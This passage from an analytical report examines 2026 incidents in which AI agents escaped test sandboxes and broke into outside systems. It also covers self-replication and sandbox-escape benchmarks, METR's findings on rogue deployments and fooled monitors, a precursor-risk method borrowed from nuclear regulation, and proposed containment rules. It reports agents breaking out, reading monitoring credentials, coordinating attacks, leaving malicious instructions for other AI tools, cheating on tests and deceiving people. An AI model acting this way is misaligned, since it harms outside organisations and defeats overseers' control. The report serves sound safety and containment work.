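Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. In the invented example, a ratio of 3 raised the estimate from 10% to 25%. Applying that ratio once for each of the eight break-ins at Irregular would raise it above 99.8%, even though all eight may have resulted from one or two faults at one company. All four of Anthropic's incidents, including the one in January, also took place in environments built by the same evaluation partner. The 2026 cases therefore provide few independent pieces of evidence that test environments fail.

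In July AISI published broader evidence about how agents behave, in a study of cheating in its hacking evaluations. By its definition, an agent cheats when it pursues its goal through a step that is outside the task's scope or that the instructions clearly forbid. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. The definition covers actions much milder than breaking into a stranger's computer, but these results do not depend on Irregular's mistake or on OpenAI's message board.

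Models from different developers are not fully independent either, because the companies use similar methods to train them for long tasks. This overlap should not make us discount the evidence in the way a shared evaluator does. We can learn little from Irregular's mistake about models that somebody else tests next year, but those models will probably be trained in much the same way. If that training encourages agents to ignore limits, seeing several developers' models do so is a reason to expect more of it.

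How much to discount for overlap between the incidents is a matter of judgement, and people who agree about what every agent did can still reach very different estimates. Suppose three people start at 10%, and the incidents at Irregular, OpenAI and AISI each have an invented ratio of 3. The person who treats the incidents as fully independent ends at 75%, and the one who thinks they all reveal the same thing ends at 25%. The third person gives the second and third incidents a ratio of 1.5 each, because they overlap with the first, and ends at 43%.

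The later disclosures are also weaker evidence than they seem because of how OpenAI selects them. Its framework prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions. This is sensible for researchers who want to learn from failures, but it makes the published cases more varied and surprising than the agents' usual misbehaviour. Anyone who counts each new report as a fresh warning will therefore raise their estimate of the risk too far.

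## What would have to be added for such an incident to become a catastrophe?

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told a US Senate hearing in September that the recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that next time "we may not be so lucky", according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Nuclear regulators estimate how much luck an event involved by taking everything that failed as given and working out how likely the remaining defences were to fail as well. This method cannot yet produce trustworthy numbers for AI agents, but it can show which steps towards a catastrophe, meaning deaths or damage on a national scale, have already happened and which are missing.

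### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that contains some, but not all, of the steps of a serious accident. In this programme, that accident is damage to a reactor's core, which can follow if the core loses its cooling.

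Nuclear plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, whose staff screen every report. If an event looks dangerous enough, analysts map what failed onto the accident sequences in a risk model of the plant, as NRC (1999) describes. In the model, they treat the equipment that failed as unavailable and give everything else its usual chance of working. The result is the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong.

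Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Most precursors are therefore a long way from an accident. In one of its annual reports, the NRC counted 138 precursors over the previous decade, while the last significant one dated from 2002.

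The programme covers two kinds of event. An initiating event is something that happens to the plant, such as losing its outside power supply. The threshold for these events is often higher than one in a million, because they must be at least as dangerous as a permanent loss of the plant's normal cooling with all its safety equipment intact. This rule screens out routine shutdowns. A degraded condition is equipment that would not have worked if needed, such as a backup generator that was out of order for a month. Even if nothing else went wrong during that month, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

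In the 2026 cases, the break-in at Hugging Face resembles an initiating event, and the internet connection that nobody at Anthropic knew about resembles a degraded condition. The connection was dangerous for as long as it stayed open, including in runs where Claude never used it, so counting only break-ins misses this kind of danger.

### Three paths

An incident like those of 2026 could lead to a catastrophe in at least three ways. An agent could keep going, gather resources and resist attempts to stop it. It could cause severe harm by accident while trying only to do its task. Or people could exploit what it leaves behind. "Not seen" in the table means that no published case contains the step.

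| Path | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway agent | Keeps unauthorised access for days | Seen in 2026 |
| Runaway agent | Gains computing power or money | Computing power seen in 2026, on a small scale; money not seen |
| Runaway agent | Copies itself to outside machines | Seen only in tests |
| Runaway agent | Resists a determined shutdown | Not seen |
| Runaway agent | Causes large harm | Not seen |
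| Accident | Affects systems it never targeted | Seen in 2026 |
| Accident | Its code keeps spreading without further help | Seen only in tests |
| Accident | The code or the agent disrupts a hospital, power or payment system | Not seen |
| Accident | Backups and manual procedures fail too | Not seen |
| Leftovers | Leaves credentials, tools or openings behind | Seen in 2026 |
| Leftovers | Somebody else uses them | Seen in 2026, but only by other agents |
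| Leftovers | A person uses them to cause severe harm | Not seen |

### An agent that keeps going

OpenAI's agents kept access to outside systems for days in July, so the first step has happened. The second has happened only in a weak form, because the agents used the Modal customer's machine as a base for reaching other systems but did not run copies of themselves there. They also tried to create accounts on Hugging Face, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not observed any attempt succeed. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number and failed.

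AISI had expected obtaining resources to be the easier part of self-replication. It used fault tree analysis, a safety-engineering technique that works backwards from an outcome to everything it requires, to identify four abilities an agent needs to replicate on its own. The agent must obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), set itself up on new machines and stay there. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI tested the five best models then available on these abilities. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. The tests were simplified and covered each ability separately, and AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could complete the whole process or would try to.

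*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has since demonstrated the copying step from start to finish. It tested agents on a network of machines with known kinds of weakness. An agent succeeded if it broke into a machine and started a working model there, with a copy of its own harness and prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Two models from the previous generation, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, succeeded in 6% and 0%. A successful copy could then attack another machine and make further copies.

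In these results, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed copies of Qwen, a less capable model whose weights anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the smaller of the two succeeded in 33% of attempts using a single graphics processor. To do the same, an agent running on a leading company's model would first have to steal that model's weights, and none of the published incidents involved such a theft. The agent could instead hand its work to a weaker open model, but that model would lack the capability that makes the original agent most dangerous.

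Copying matters because it would take away the developer's simplest remedy, which is to end the agent's run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could do this, but a copy on someone else's machine would have kept running.

The best evidence on shutdown comes from METR. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with information about how the companies used and monitored them. It was looking for a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or made one that would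 survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The summer's attacks, which came after the report, were fairly consistent with it. The agents on the message board ran for days without OpenAI's knowledge, but OpenAI could stop them once it looked. METR also found that agents could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which an agent would need to keep running while people tried to find it and shut it down. This is somewhat reassuring, though METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

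In a METR experiment, a researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hardest thinking in writing, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to do what the researcher did. This conclusion would no longer hold if a future model could plan without writing anything down.

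Tests of shutdown resistance are at an early stage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process repeatedly cuts back the services an agent has deployed, and researchers watch whether the agent copies itself elsewhere. An automated process is a far weaker opponent than a security team, so even a high success rate would be little evidence that an agent could survive a determined shutdown.

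The last thing that would have to be added is motive. In its breakdown of replication, AISI cited an experiment in which Anthropic had trained a model to behave against its own values, and the model tried to copy its weights out of the company's reach. AISI suggested that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motivation, might be preventing this outside the laboratory. Evidence since then suggests the opposite. Ability has grown quickly, yet METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. METR did find that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) puts the number of incidents in METR's report at 44.

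A runaway agent would not necessarily need to want power, because a long enough task could give it a reason to keep its access and avoid interruption. The 2026 agents had such tasks, but none is known to have gone that far. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar overall judgement about one kind of risk, agreeing with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

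### Severe harm by accident

An agent can do harm by accident without having to survive or hide, which are the things current agents are worst at. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems, but it did not spread from machine to machine. A worse incident would need code that copied itself to other machines, or a victim that many others depended on.

AISI's July tests contained a hint of the first. One agent left malicious instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and follow them. If a tool had followed the instructions and passed them on, the attack could have spread without further action by the agent. According to AISI, a member of the public suspected that some of the agent's code was malicious and opened it inside an isolated environment.

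The second would require an agent to disrupt something like a hospital, a power grid or a payment network, and no published case comes close. Agents chose their victims for reasons connected to the test, such as a shared name or a belief that a company held useful files, so a hospital would become a target only if it happened to fit such a reason. An agent could also harm a hospital indirectly by damaging a cloud provider or software package that the hospital used. At Hugging Face, one agent held a key that it could have used to delete the company's servers, so a mistaken command could have taken the platform offline.

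Industrial systems have some protection of their own. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told the Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. This was misuse, since a person was directing the attack, but the same defence would have worked equally well against an agent that tried to get in without being told to. Gaudette added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. The claim is plausible, though Dragos sells such monitoring.

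Even a successful attack would usually not cause a catastrophe, because hospitals can work on paper for a while and engineers can run some equipment by hand. National damage would probably require both a fault in something that thousands of organisations share and a slow response. Of the three paths, this one requires the least from the agent, and it probably leads to serious local harm much more often than to a disaster.

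### People who use what an agent leaves behind

Agents in OpenAI's and AISI's tests left keys, attack code and working accounts where others could find them. Later agents used some of these without needing contact with the earlier ones, and a criminal would not need it either.

No published case involves a person using such leftovers, but doing so requires no advance in AI and no unusual motive. Many people already look for exposed credentials.

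A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, so the risk is greatest where nobody knows that an agent has been in a system. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Gaudette told senators that AI is mostly "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, so attackers may also need less time to use their access to cause damage.

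The potential harm depends on what the agents gain access to. A test dataset is of little use to anyone, but access to a platform that distributes software could do more harm. Hugging Face is such a platform, and for a few days in July the agents had credentials for its production systems.

### A worked example

Suppose agents break out again and hold on to outside systems for several days. The first step of the runaway path has then happened, and four remain. The probability that this incident leads to a catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of those four steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The figures in this example are invented.

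| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Barriers fail independently | One barrier is weaker | Barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains lasting computing power or money | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Copies itself to outside machines | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Survives a determined shutdown | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Causes a catastrophe | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **All four** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 2,000** | **1 in 200** |

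If the barriers are independent, the total probability is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Making copying, or any other step, five times as likely would make the total five times as large. Completely losing a barrier would raise the risk more if that barrier was stronger. Losing the shutdown barrier would multiply the risk by 20, while losing the barrier to resources would multiply it by only five.

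Suppose a developer measured each barrier separately and found that agents gained resources in 20% of incidents, copied themselves in 10% and survived a shutdown in 5%. The first column multiplies these rates, which treats the failures as independent. The last column assumes that agents copy themselves only in incidents where they have already gained resources, and survive a shutdown only where they have copied themselves. The measured rates would be the same, but half the agents that gained resources would copy themselves, and half of those would survive a shutdown. All three barriers would then fail in 50 times as many incidents. At ten such incidents a year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 5% instead of 0.1%.

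Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is therefore valid only if they are conditional, meaning that each one measures how often a barrier fails when the earlier ones have already failed. Engineers rarely get to observe those cases. One exception was the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which disabled a great deal of safety equipment at once. Workers kept the reactor cool with improvised repairs that depended partly on spare parts the plant was not required to stock. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC later estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment, which is 390 times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor.

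Barriers around AI agents can also fail together. In AISI's July tests, agents had open internet access, no classifiers and no monitoring built for the evaluation, all because of how one test was designed. At OpenAI on July 19, agents that had broken out of a container read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so the failure to contain them could also have led to a failure to detect them.

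Adding more agents does not necessarily add a barrier to catastrophe. Of the 533 agents that had been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% quickly joined in. This would have been practically impossible if each agent had decided independently, with an even chance of refusing. Most of them ran on the same model and read the same messages, so using one such agent to supervise another would add little protection.

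### The missing base rates

A fair objection is that the example uses made-up numbers. The NRC has decades of reports from similar plants, so it knows roughly how often a pump or a generator fails. Nobody has such records for AI agents, and the agents change every few months. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four figures were three times too low, their product would be 81 times too low.

This objection is right about the total, and nobody should quote one in 10,000 or one in 200 as an estimate. Comparisons are much more reliable. If the barriers are independent, making copying five times as likely raises the risk fivefold whatever the other three probabilities are, because they cancel out of the comparison. A developer can therefore compare two ways of protecting a test environment without knowing the absolute risk of either.

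Some of the missing numbers can also be measured. Air and colleagues' 81% is a rough success rate for one step under easy conditions, and a developer could stage drills to measure how quickly it can find and stop its own agents. Nuclear regulators also started with imperfect numbers. The NRC says one aim of its programme is to partly check the accident scenarios that risk models predict, so real events help to correct the models. The programme also pools events from all plants, because a single plant has too few. AI developers could pool their incidents in the same way.

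### Do small accidents share causes with large ones?

If the agents in 2026 were only trying to pass their tests, the summer's incidents could be a poor guide to the catastrophe that people fear most. A developer might stop its agents from cheating on tests and learn nothing about whether a future model would try to escape permanently. Similarly, a factory can reduce cuts and falls without making an explosion less likely, because the causes are different.

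The objection rules out predicting disasters by counting minor accidents, but the NRC's analysts count an event only if it removed a barrier on a specific route to core damage. They discard the rest. In fiscal year 2013, 27 candidate events fell below the one-in-a-million line, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Applied to 2026, the same filter would discard most of the failed requests to government websites and keep the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Those credentials would help an agent on the runaway path whether it was pursuing a test score or something much worse, so a weak boundary is a shared cause even when the agents' goals differ.

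The reply does not hold for motive. A model, unlike a reactor part, might behave well because it is being watched, and training that punishes visible misbehaviour could teach it to hide the rest. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes the question of whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. A model that successfully hid its aims would produce no precursor incidents that revealed its motive, so an analyst who relied on past incidents would rate it as safer than one that cheated openly.

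## What would keep an agent inside its test environment?

A containment standard needs rules that keep an agent inside its test environment and rules for what people must do when it gets out. The preventive rules follow fairly directly from the failures of 2026, and parts of them are already written down. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, released in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, but most concern detecting, handling and reporting incidents. The practices Anthropic set in August for organisations that test its models come closer to a preventive standard.

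Outsiders also need to be able to check that each rule is followed, because otherwise they have to take compliance on trust. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for comparing test environments, includes this in its definition of a sandbox, which requires a meaningful boundary and a way of capturing evidence.

### Assume that the agent will find a flaw

OpenAI set its controls to balance security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Between June 26 and July 13, its agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in the package service. Fixing each flaw as it was discovered would not have been enough, because the agents kept finding new ones.

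A standard should therefore require a written threat model that states what the attacker can do and which defences have to hold. The threat model should assume that the agent can find and use an unknown flaw in any single component. The US agencies similarly advise operators to expect agents to frequently exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

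An outside tester can check whether the environment would still contain an agent that had taken over one component, such as the package service. The tester doesn't need to find an unknown flaw, because the developer provides administrator access to that component. If the tester can then reach the internet or someone else's run, the design fails the test.

No environment can hold an agent that breaks every component at once, so the threat model should state how many components can fail together before the agent gets out. One failure should never be enough to let it out, and in the riskiest tests two shouldn't be either.

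### Match the strictness to the model and the test

SandboxEscapeBench is the best public measure of how well agents break out of sandboxes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scenarios, each with a known kind of weakness planted. The agent works inside a container and has to read a file on the machine outside. That machine is a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so an agent that escapes the container is still inside a sandbox. Four scenarios involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software that runs individual containers, and six involve the kernel, the core of the operating system.

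AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* first reported in March 2026 that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped the sandbox in about half of their attempts. Neither model solved any scenario at the two highest of the five difficulty levels. The paper estimated that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Marchand and colleagues soon had to update it because Claude Mythos Preview had solved every scenario at least once in five attempts.

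The comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt and the older ones only 2.5 million, and success rose steadily with the token budget. But Mythos Preview might have scored higher if its sandboxes had been sturdier. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the agent crashed the sandbox while trying to get out. In practice a crash would probably alert somebody, so it is reasonable to count these attempts as failures.

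A high score on the benchmark shows that an ordinary container is not enough, but a low score is only weak reassurance, because the benchmark uses known weaknesses and does not test whether an agent can break out of a virtual machine. A low score can also reflect a lack of effort. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out.

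A standard should use such results to set tiers, with stricter rules for more capable models. Anthropic has observed that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The tier should also depend on the risk of the test. A hacking test with the safeguards off belongs in the strictest tier. So does any test that deliberately gives an agent an impossible task, as the attack on Epoch AI's website showed.

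METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for the software METR uses to run evaluations, describes a working system with two levels of isolation. At the "strict" level, a sandbox runs without special privileges, has a barrier between it and the machine's kernel, and can reach only what the person who launched the test has allowed. If any of these controls is missing, the software will not start the test. But the default is the weaker "standard" level, which is convenient for tasks that cannot run at the strict level. A containment standard should make the strict level the default for risky tests, so that a forgotten setting leaves the agent with less access.

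People often suggest two older schemes as models for such tiers. Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels, and the research institute RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers. The chief executive of Coder points out in TechRadar that RAND designed its levels to prevent the theft of model weights.

| | Biosafety levels | RAND's security levels | Tiers for agent tests |
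|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect workers and the public from microbes | Stop people from stealing a model's weights | Stop an agent from affecting outside systems |
| Where the threat starts | Inside | Mostly outside | Inside |
| Does the threat look for weaknesses? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What sets the level | The microbe and the work done with it | The strength of the attacker | The model's ability and the risk of the test |

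A containment standard would have to combine the approaches of biosafety levels and RAND's security levels. Biosafety levels are designed to keep something dangerous inside, as an evaluation must, but not something that deliberately looks for a way out. RAND's levels are designed to stop intelligent attackers, but they protect model weights, and a developer could guard its weights very well and still leave its sandboxes with a route to the internet.

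Biosafety levels also rely on knowledge that evaluators lack. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it is handling, but developers test a model because, as Anthropic notes, they do not yet know what it can do. A new model should therefore start in the tier of the most capable earlier model, or a stricter one, and move down only if its test results justify the change. An outsider could verify this by reading the rule that assigns tiers and checking a random sample of past runs against it.

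### Block outbound access, including the indirect kind

A standard should require sandboxes to deny all outbound access by default. It should also treat anything a shared service can reach as reachable from the sandbox, because agents have escaped through OpenAI's package service.

Anthropic now tells its evaluation partners to allow only one outside connection, to the model itself, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Evaluators can load software packages before the run starts so the agent doesn't need a package service. METR warns about a route that is easier to miss, the web search and code execution tools that some AI companies run for models on their own servers. The sandbox's network rules have no effect there, so METR advises users to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access.

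For tests that need the internet, the US agencies recommend a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for all traffic. AISI, whose agents had open internet access in July, has also tightened its controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But a gateway is also a shared service, so the threat model has to assume that an agent may take it over. The safety of a list of permitted sites also depends on what agents can do on those sites. The agents that posted on a German wiki had permission only to read the web.

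An outsider can check this rule by setting up a server on the internet and trying to contact it from inside the sandbox, both directly and through every service the sandbox can use. If any message arrives, the environment has outbound access, even if it is documented as isolated.

### Give each run its own virtual machine

Containers on the same machine share one kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel can reach everything else on the machine. OpenAI's agents did this on July 19 using a published flaw. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the agent has another barrier to break. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that this kind of separation should be the minimum, with a container inside it to restrict the agent further.

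The network rules also have to operate outside the virtual machine. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service.

An outsider can test containment by starting with full control of one virtual machine and trying to reach a neighbouring run or change the network rules. They should also ask about exceptions. METR's hardened sandboxes, for example, cannot use graphics processors, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container without the extra barrier around the kernel. METR makes users switch this exception on explicitly, which at least leaves a record.

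### Share nothing between runs

OpenAI gave many of its agents the same credentials for the package service. In May the agents used them to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. In early July OpenAI stopped giving these credentials to new runs, but agents could still leave messages and stolen keys in the service's storage.

A standard should require each run to have its own credentials, which expire when the run ends and give access only to what the task needs. No run should be able to write anything that another run can read. Making a shared service read-only does not ensure this if agents can see each other's past requests, because a request can contain a message. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the operator destroys after one run.

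This is probably the easiest rule for an outsider to check. The outsider leaves a harmless marker everywhere an agent can write during a run, ends that run, starts another and looks for the marker.

### Use names that cannot belong to anyone

Irregular checked its fictional company's name but missed a real domain, and even a perfect check would eventually go out of date. The internet's naming rules reserve a few endings, such as ".test" and ".example", that nobody can register. Designers can give every invented target an address with one of these endings.

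The rule has to cover company names and software package names as well as web addresses, since two of Gemini's break-ins began with a search for a company's name and Claude Mythos 5's attack began with the name of a missing package. Designers should check company names and make sure any package named in a scenario either exists inside the sandbox or has a name the public registry will not accept.

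An outsider can look up every name in the scenario on the day of the run. The check takes little effort. If Irregular had done it thoroughly, it could have prevented about half of the eight break-ins in its environments, though it would not have closed the open connection.

### Write the scope into the prompt

Anthropic left the scope out of its prompts in the cases it disclosed in July. It now asks evaluators to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

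The wording of the agent's instructions matters because the environment may be misconfigured. An instruction not to use a connection still applies if the connection turns out to be live, but telling the agent that no connection exists would mislead it.

Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. Marchand and colleagues did this by writing a working solution for each of their 18 scenarios. An outsider can run such a solution and compare the boundaries stated in the prompt with the actual network settings.

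Written limits on what an agent may do should not count as a layer of containment, because OpenAI's agents and GPT-6 Astra both sometimes ignored clear limits. A clear prompt probably reduces how often agents try to leave the test environment, but the environment still has to block the attempts they make.

### Test every path before launch

To catch faults like the open connection at Irregular, Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. If the model succeeds, it must stop and report it. People must supervise the model closely, and the attempt should take place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the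 US agencies add that operators should use AI for such tests only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

Even sandbox specialists miss escape routes. While Marchand and colleagues were developing their benchmark, models found four unintended ways out, some through default login details that nobody had changed. Many attempts on the benchmark cost only about a dollar, so evaluators can afford to repeat such tests often.

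An agent that fails to escape in a short trial may still succeed in an evaluation that runs for days, because success on the benchmark rose with the token budget. The trial should therefore give the agent at least as large a token budget as the real run. Evaluators also have to repeat the trial when anything changes because, as OpenAI observes, several small and seemingly unrelated changes can together open a gap in containment.

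An outsider can test the pre-launch check by opening one forbidden connection, with the developer's agreement, and then asking staff to launch an evaluation as usual. If the launch goes ahead, the check does not work.

### Why the layers must be independent

Suppose that a sandbox has two layers, each of which fails once in 100 times. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together once in 10,000 times:

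0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both. This shared cause occurs once in 1,000 times. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each layer, are still independent, so the total is:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

Both layers now fail together about once in 900 times, roughly 11 times as often as before, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce the risk only to about one in 1,000. A third layer that also failed once in 100 times but shared no cause of failure with the others would reduce it to about one in 90,000. Developers may therefore gain more from removing a shared cause than from adding another layer.

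OpenAI's package service was a shared cause of failure for three protections: a barrier between the sandboxes and the internet, a barrier between runs, and limits on what each agent could do. The service had connections beyond the internet barrier, stored files that agents in different runs could read, and issued credentials that partly set each agent's limits. Agents that took over the service could get past all three protections. The protections were separate on paper, and each would have looked reasonable to someone who inspected it alone.

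An outsider can look for shared causes of failure by listing what each layer of protection depends on. Two layers that depend on the same service, password, administrator or piece of software are not independent. The US agencies and OpenAI both favour several layers, and OpenAI now says they should be independent, but nobody has published a measure of how independent any developer's layers are.

### Why rare failures still happen

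Evaluators run so many tests that even a very small failure rate matters. If containment fails in one run out of 100,000, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 runs is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

If containment failed once in every 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure over the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would be about 76%. To keep the chance of any failure in 100,000 runs to 1%, containment could fail only about once in 10 million runs. The two independent layers in the earlier example, which fail together once in 10,000 runs, would let an agent out about ten times in 100,000 runs.

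This formula holds only if runs are independent, and sometimes they are not. A connection left open by mistake exposes every run in that environment, and the number of separately configured environments then matters more than the number of runs. If agents can leave one another notes, a single escape also makes the next one more likely, which is another reason to share nothing between runs.

It is also hard for an outsider to prove a very low failure rate by testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, an inspector would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Showing that a single layer fails less than once in 100 times takes only about 300. An inspector could therefore test each layer with the others switched off, in a place where an escape would do no harm, and multiply the failure rates. But this works only if the layers fail independently, so the inspector still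 has to examine the design.

### Scoring a sandbox

A benchmark such as SandboxEscapeBench measures the agent, but a standard also needs a way to describe the sandbox. AISI's August 2025 scheme classifies isolation by the tools the agent can use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the agent can reach over the network. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that began in March 2026, is more detailed and divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host machine, limits on computing resources, access to files, access to networks, handling of credentials, control over the agent's actions, and records of what it did.

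Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The agent can simply ignore the limit |
| 2 | Software enforces it, but an operator could reconfigure it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and nothing can undo it during the run |
| 4 | The thing to protect is not inside the sandbox at all |

Separate scores are useful because a sandbox can be strong in one layer and weak in another. E2B, a commercial sandbox, scores 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets stored in the sandbox. The taxonomy's author believes that the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security.

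In TechRadar, the chief executive of Coder tried to score OpenAI's test environment from OpenAI's early statements. He gave the network boundary a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1, but could not score separation from the host, resource limits or file access because OpenAI had not described them. A standard could require developers to publish enough for an outsider to assign all seven scores.

The scores are less reliable than they look, because the project scored its 26 products mostly from documentation rather than tests, and the first version is still awaiting review by other specialists. The method for combining products is also flawed for this purpose. It takes the higher score in each layer, so adding a product can never lower the total. But a new product can give an agent another way out, as OpenAI's package service did. Two network controls that each score 3 also combine to 3, whether they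 are fully independent or share a flaw that would make both fail.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

Both companies announced changes in August that cover most of these requirements.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | New design assumes that any one workload, service or machine may fall | Concedes that it had relied largely on one layer and needed several | Whether the new layers are independent |
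| Tiers | Stricter rules for high-risk or untrusted work | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests | Whether every risky test gets the stricter rules |
| Outbound access | High-risk work has no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies stored web content | Own clusters block outbound traffic by default, and partners' tests have no internet by default | Whether an indirect route remains |
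| Virtual machines | Required for high-risk or untrusted code | Own models are searching its virtual machines for ways out | Whether an outside team could break out |
| Nothing shared | Removed the package service from this environment, and is isolating, restricting or replacing others | Retiring shared internal services | Whether one run can still leave something for another |
| Invented names | No rule announced in August | No rule announced in August | Whether either company checks names |
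| Written scope | Reviews prompts before work resumes | Required in every prompt | Whether partners comply |
| Tests before launch | Automated tests in development | Required before every evaluation | What the tests have found |

The list shows real progress on the network and virtual machines, where the July failures were worst. It shows the least progress on invented names, perhaps because the duplicate names occurred in Irregular's environments rather than the companies' own.

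Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says many of its changes are still under way. The outside advisers it names, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its findings about the incident, which is different from testing the new isolation. OpenAI's safety group and a board committee have reviewed the plans, but both are part of the company's own governance. Anthropic says it follows the new practices itself and has resumed outside hacking tests under them, but it has not explained how it checks that its partners comply. AISI finished the first phase of its own changes with support from the NCSC and has resumed most of its evaluations.

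An independent test would be especially valuable at OpenAI. The company has reported that on September 20, after it had announced the new controls, an agent in a training run got past its network filtering.

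## What must happen when an agent gets out?

No test environment will hold every agent, so a containment standard also has to cover how to detect, stop, report and investigate an escape. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but each time the tests either carried on or soon resumed.

### The warnings at OpenAI

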